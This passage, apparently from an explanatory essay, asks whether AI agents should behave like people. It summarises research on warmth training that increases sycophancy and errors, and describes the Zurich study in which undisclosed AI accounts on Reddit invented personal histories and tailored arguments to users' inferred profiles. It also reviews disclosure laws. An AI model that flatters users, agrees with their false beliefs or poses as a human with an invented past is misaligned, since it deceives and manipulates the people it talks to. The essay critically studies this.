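The side effects were mostly small. All five models trained to express feelings scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower than their twins on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. They were also up to 3.6 points more likely to guess when a question about people did not contain enough information to answer it. But they gave slightly more correct answers in a test where users often suggested an answer.

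These comparisons do not show how much the models changed from their original versions. Reversing the reward may have made the twins more careful, which would make the other models look worse. Ishikawa and colleagues chose this comparison because almost any extra training tends to lower a model's scores, but it cannot show whether one kind of training did harm or the other helped.

A defender of human-like conduct can reply that a model can be kind without inventing a past. It could tell the person getting divorced that many people find the first few months the hardest, if that is true, and ask how they are sleeping. This would offer much of the same comfort as the friend's remark. An invented past is also harmless in a story or role-play the user asked for, since nobody takes it as a claim about the model.

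### Does a warm model make more mistakes?

People often soften the truth or tell white lies to protect a relationship. A model that learns to sound kind may pick up these habits too, even if it makes no false claims about itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, suspected that this would happen.

Researchers trained five models on real chatbot conversations in which the chatbots' replies had been rewritten in a warmer tone, then asked the models factual and medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When users stated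 a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

Any extra training might have caused this, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Depending on the model and task, error rates rose by up to 3 points or fell by up to 13. This suggests the warm style was responsible.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on a larger set of similar conversations but included a version with the original replies unchanged. Training on the original replies lowered the three models' TruthfulQA scores by 9, 9 and 3 points, while training on warm replies lowered them by 9, 6 and 2. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is training on conversations that differ from the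 test questions.

The comparison also has a weakness. A model rewrote the warm replies but not the original ones, so rewriting could have improved the text enough to hide some harm from the warmth. A neutral rewrite by the same model would be a better control. Cold rewriting is closer to that, but a cold style might itself improve accuracy.

Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that tone does matter for honesty. They trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. In one version every answer was warm, while in the other the tone depended on the task: direct for maths, firm for false beliefs, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The table shows how often each model stayed honest when the researchers pressured it to contradict its own beliefs.

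| Model | Before training | Always warm | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The test had only 125 questions, so the difference between the two versions of DeepSeek-R1 could be due to chance. The other two differences are larger, and both favour the varied tone.

In the same study, a model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy became more empathetic but recalled fewer facts and was less honest. This was a single training run of one model, with no comparison run using a different reward, so it suggests a possible risk but does not establish that the empathy reward caused these losses.

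Designers can probably make models both warm and accurate by training for both. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a method that made models warmer and safer, although their general knowledge declined modestly. The risk comes from rewarding warmth in every situation. A friend who says that a bad haircut looks fine is being kind, but a medical chatbot fails at its job if it agrees with a patient's mistaken idea about a drug.

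### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

The third objection is that an agent can deceive people simply by passing for a person. Language models passed for people in Jones and Bergen's test, but the interrogators there knew that one of the two witnesses was a program. Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to persuade them otherwise, had no such warning. In April 2025, the forum's moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been testing AI accounts on members without their consent.

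The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over several months. Some invented personal histories, including one that claimed to be a male survivor of rape and another a trauma counsellor. The researchers also had a model guess some users' age, gender and politics from their earlier posts to tailor its arguments to them. In a draft paper, they reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments typically did. After an outcry, they decided not to publish the paper.

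It is fair to defend a comment on the grounds that a good argument is equally good whoever wrote it, if the comment contains only reasoning and facts that readers can check. This defence does not cover the supposed survivor's comments, because readers had to take the account's experience on trust. They also lost the chance to decide whether to spend an evening debating with a machine.

### What the law requires

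Several governments have responded to this kind of deception with disclosure rules. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people. Providers must design these systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. This duty applies from August 2, 2026.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. If a chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, its operator must give a clear notice that it is not. The operator must also give users it knows to be minors a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The law exempts video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss topics such as self-harm.

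In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would require providers to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

The European and Californian rules both depend on what a reasonable person would think, so the better an agent imitates people, the harder it is for its provider to argue that no notice is needed. Neither rule forbids human-like conduct as such, so a companion chatbot can still joke, hesitate and use slang.

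A chatbot can disclose that it is an AI and still mislead people about having feelings. When asked, Ishikawa and colleagues' models said that they were AI, but also that they felt anxious about death. A lonely user could know that a chatbot is a machine and still believe that it would suffer if they closed their account. The researchers warn that human-like behaviour may lead users to trust a system too much.

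### When nobody is deceived

Many human-like agents are used in settings where no one is deceived. Developers who test a chatbot with a user simulator know that the simulator is not a person, and people who play a video game know that its characters are software. In the Diplomacy tournament, people did not know which player was the agent, but they had agreed to play in games that might include one.

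This reply is convincing, but it covers only the use, not the model itself. Someone could still use a simulator of one particular person for the kind of fraud that Wang and colleagues warn about. Deception can also happen after the simulation is over. If a company surveyed 1,000 simulated customers and published the results as public opinion, it would mislead readers even though no person had talked to a machine.

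Consent also has to come from the people a machine affects, not only from the person using it. A passenger who orders a driverless taxi has agreed to ride in one, but a pedestrian in front of it has not agreed to anything. The pedestrian can usually see that the driver's seat is empty, while someone on the telephone has no such sign that the voice belongs to a machine.

### Three positions

Someone can accept some of these objections and still want agents to resemble people in some ways. The table shows what three positions imply in familiar cases.

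| Position | At an empty four-way stop | With a grieving user | In the office kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resemblance | Rolls through if most drivers do | May claim to have lost a parent | Leaves about 70% of its cups |
| Human-compatible but recognisable | Stops, then moves off when drivers expect | Is kind but invents no past | Washes up and uses the usual shelf |
| Norms for the machine's own role | Follows rules written for driverless cars | Follows a chatbot's duties, such as disclosure | Washes everyone's cups |

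An agent should behave fully as people do in user simulators and some research, where leaving out people's faults would defeat the purpose. Game characters can also behave this way if the players want it. When an agent copies people's faults among those who have not agreed to it, such as a kitchen robot that leaves dirty cups in the sink because the staff do, all three objections apply, and probably nothing outweighs them.

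Under the second position, an agent copies the human conduct that helps people predict it and work with it, such as when to give way or where to put the clean cups, but not human lapses or pretence. The driving experiments support this position because a little human data reduced collisions, while closer imitation did not reduce them further. Its weakness is that designers have to decide which human habits are useful. Waymo's cars had to become less polite before they fitted into traffic, and it was not obvious in advance how much less.

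The third position starts from the fact that a machine often has a job that no person has. A driverless taxi needs rules about when to call a remote operator and what to do when a police officer waves it through a red light. A chatbot that talks to millions of people may need stricter rules about persuasion than any one person does. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is an attempt to write norms of this kind.

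Such norms can require better conduct than people manage, but the people affected may not know or agree with them. Written rules also conflict, as in Ludwick's delivery truck example, so the agent still has to judge which one to follow.

The second and third positions work well together, because designers can write norms for what is special about the machine's role and use human custom for the rest. The office workers might agree that their robot should wash everyone's cups, put them on the left-hand shelf as people do, and keep no record of who left them in the sink. It would be normal for a colleague to remember who did, but people might stop using the kitchen if the robot kept a permanent record.
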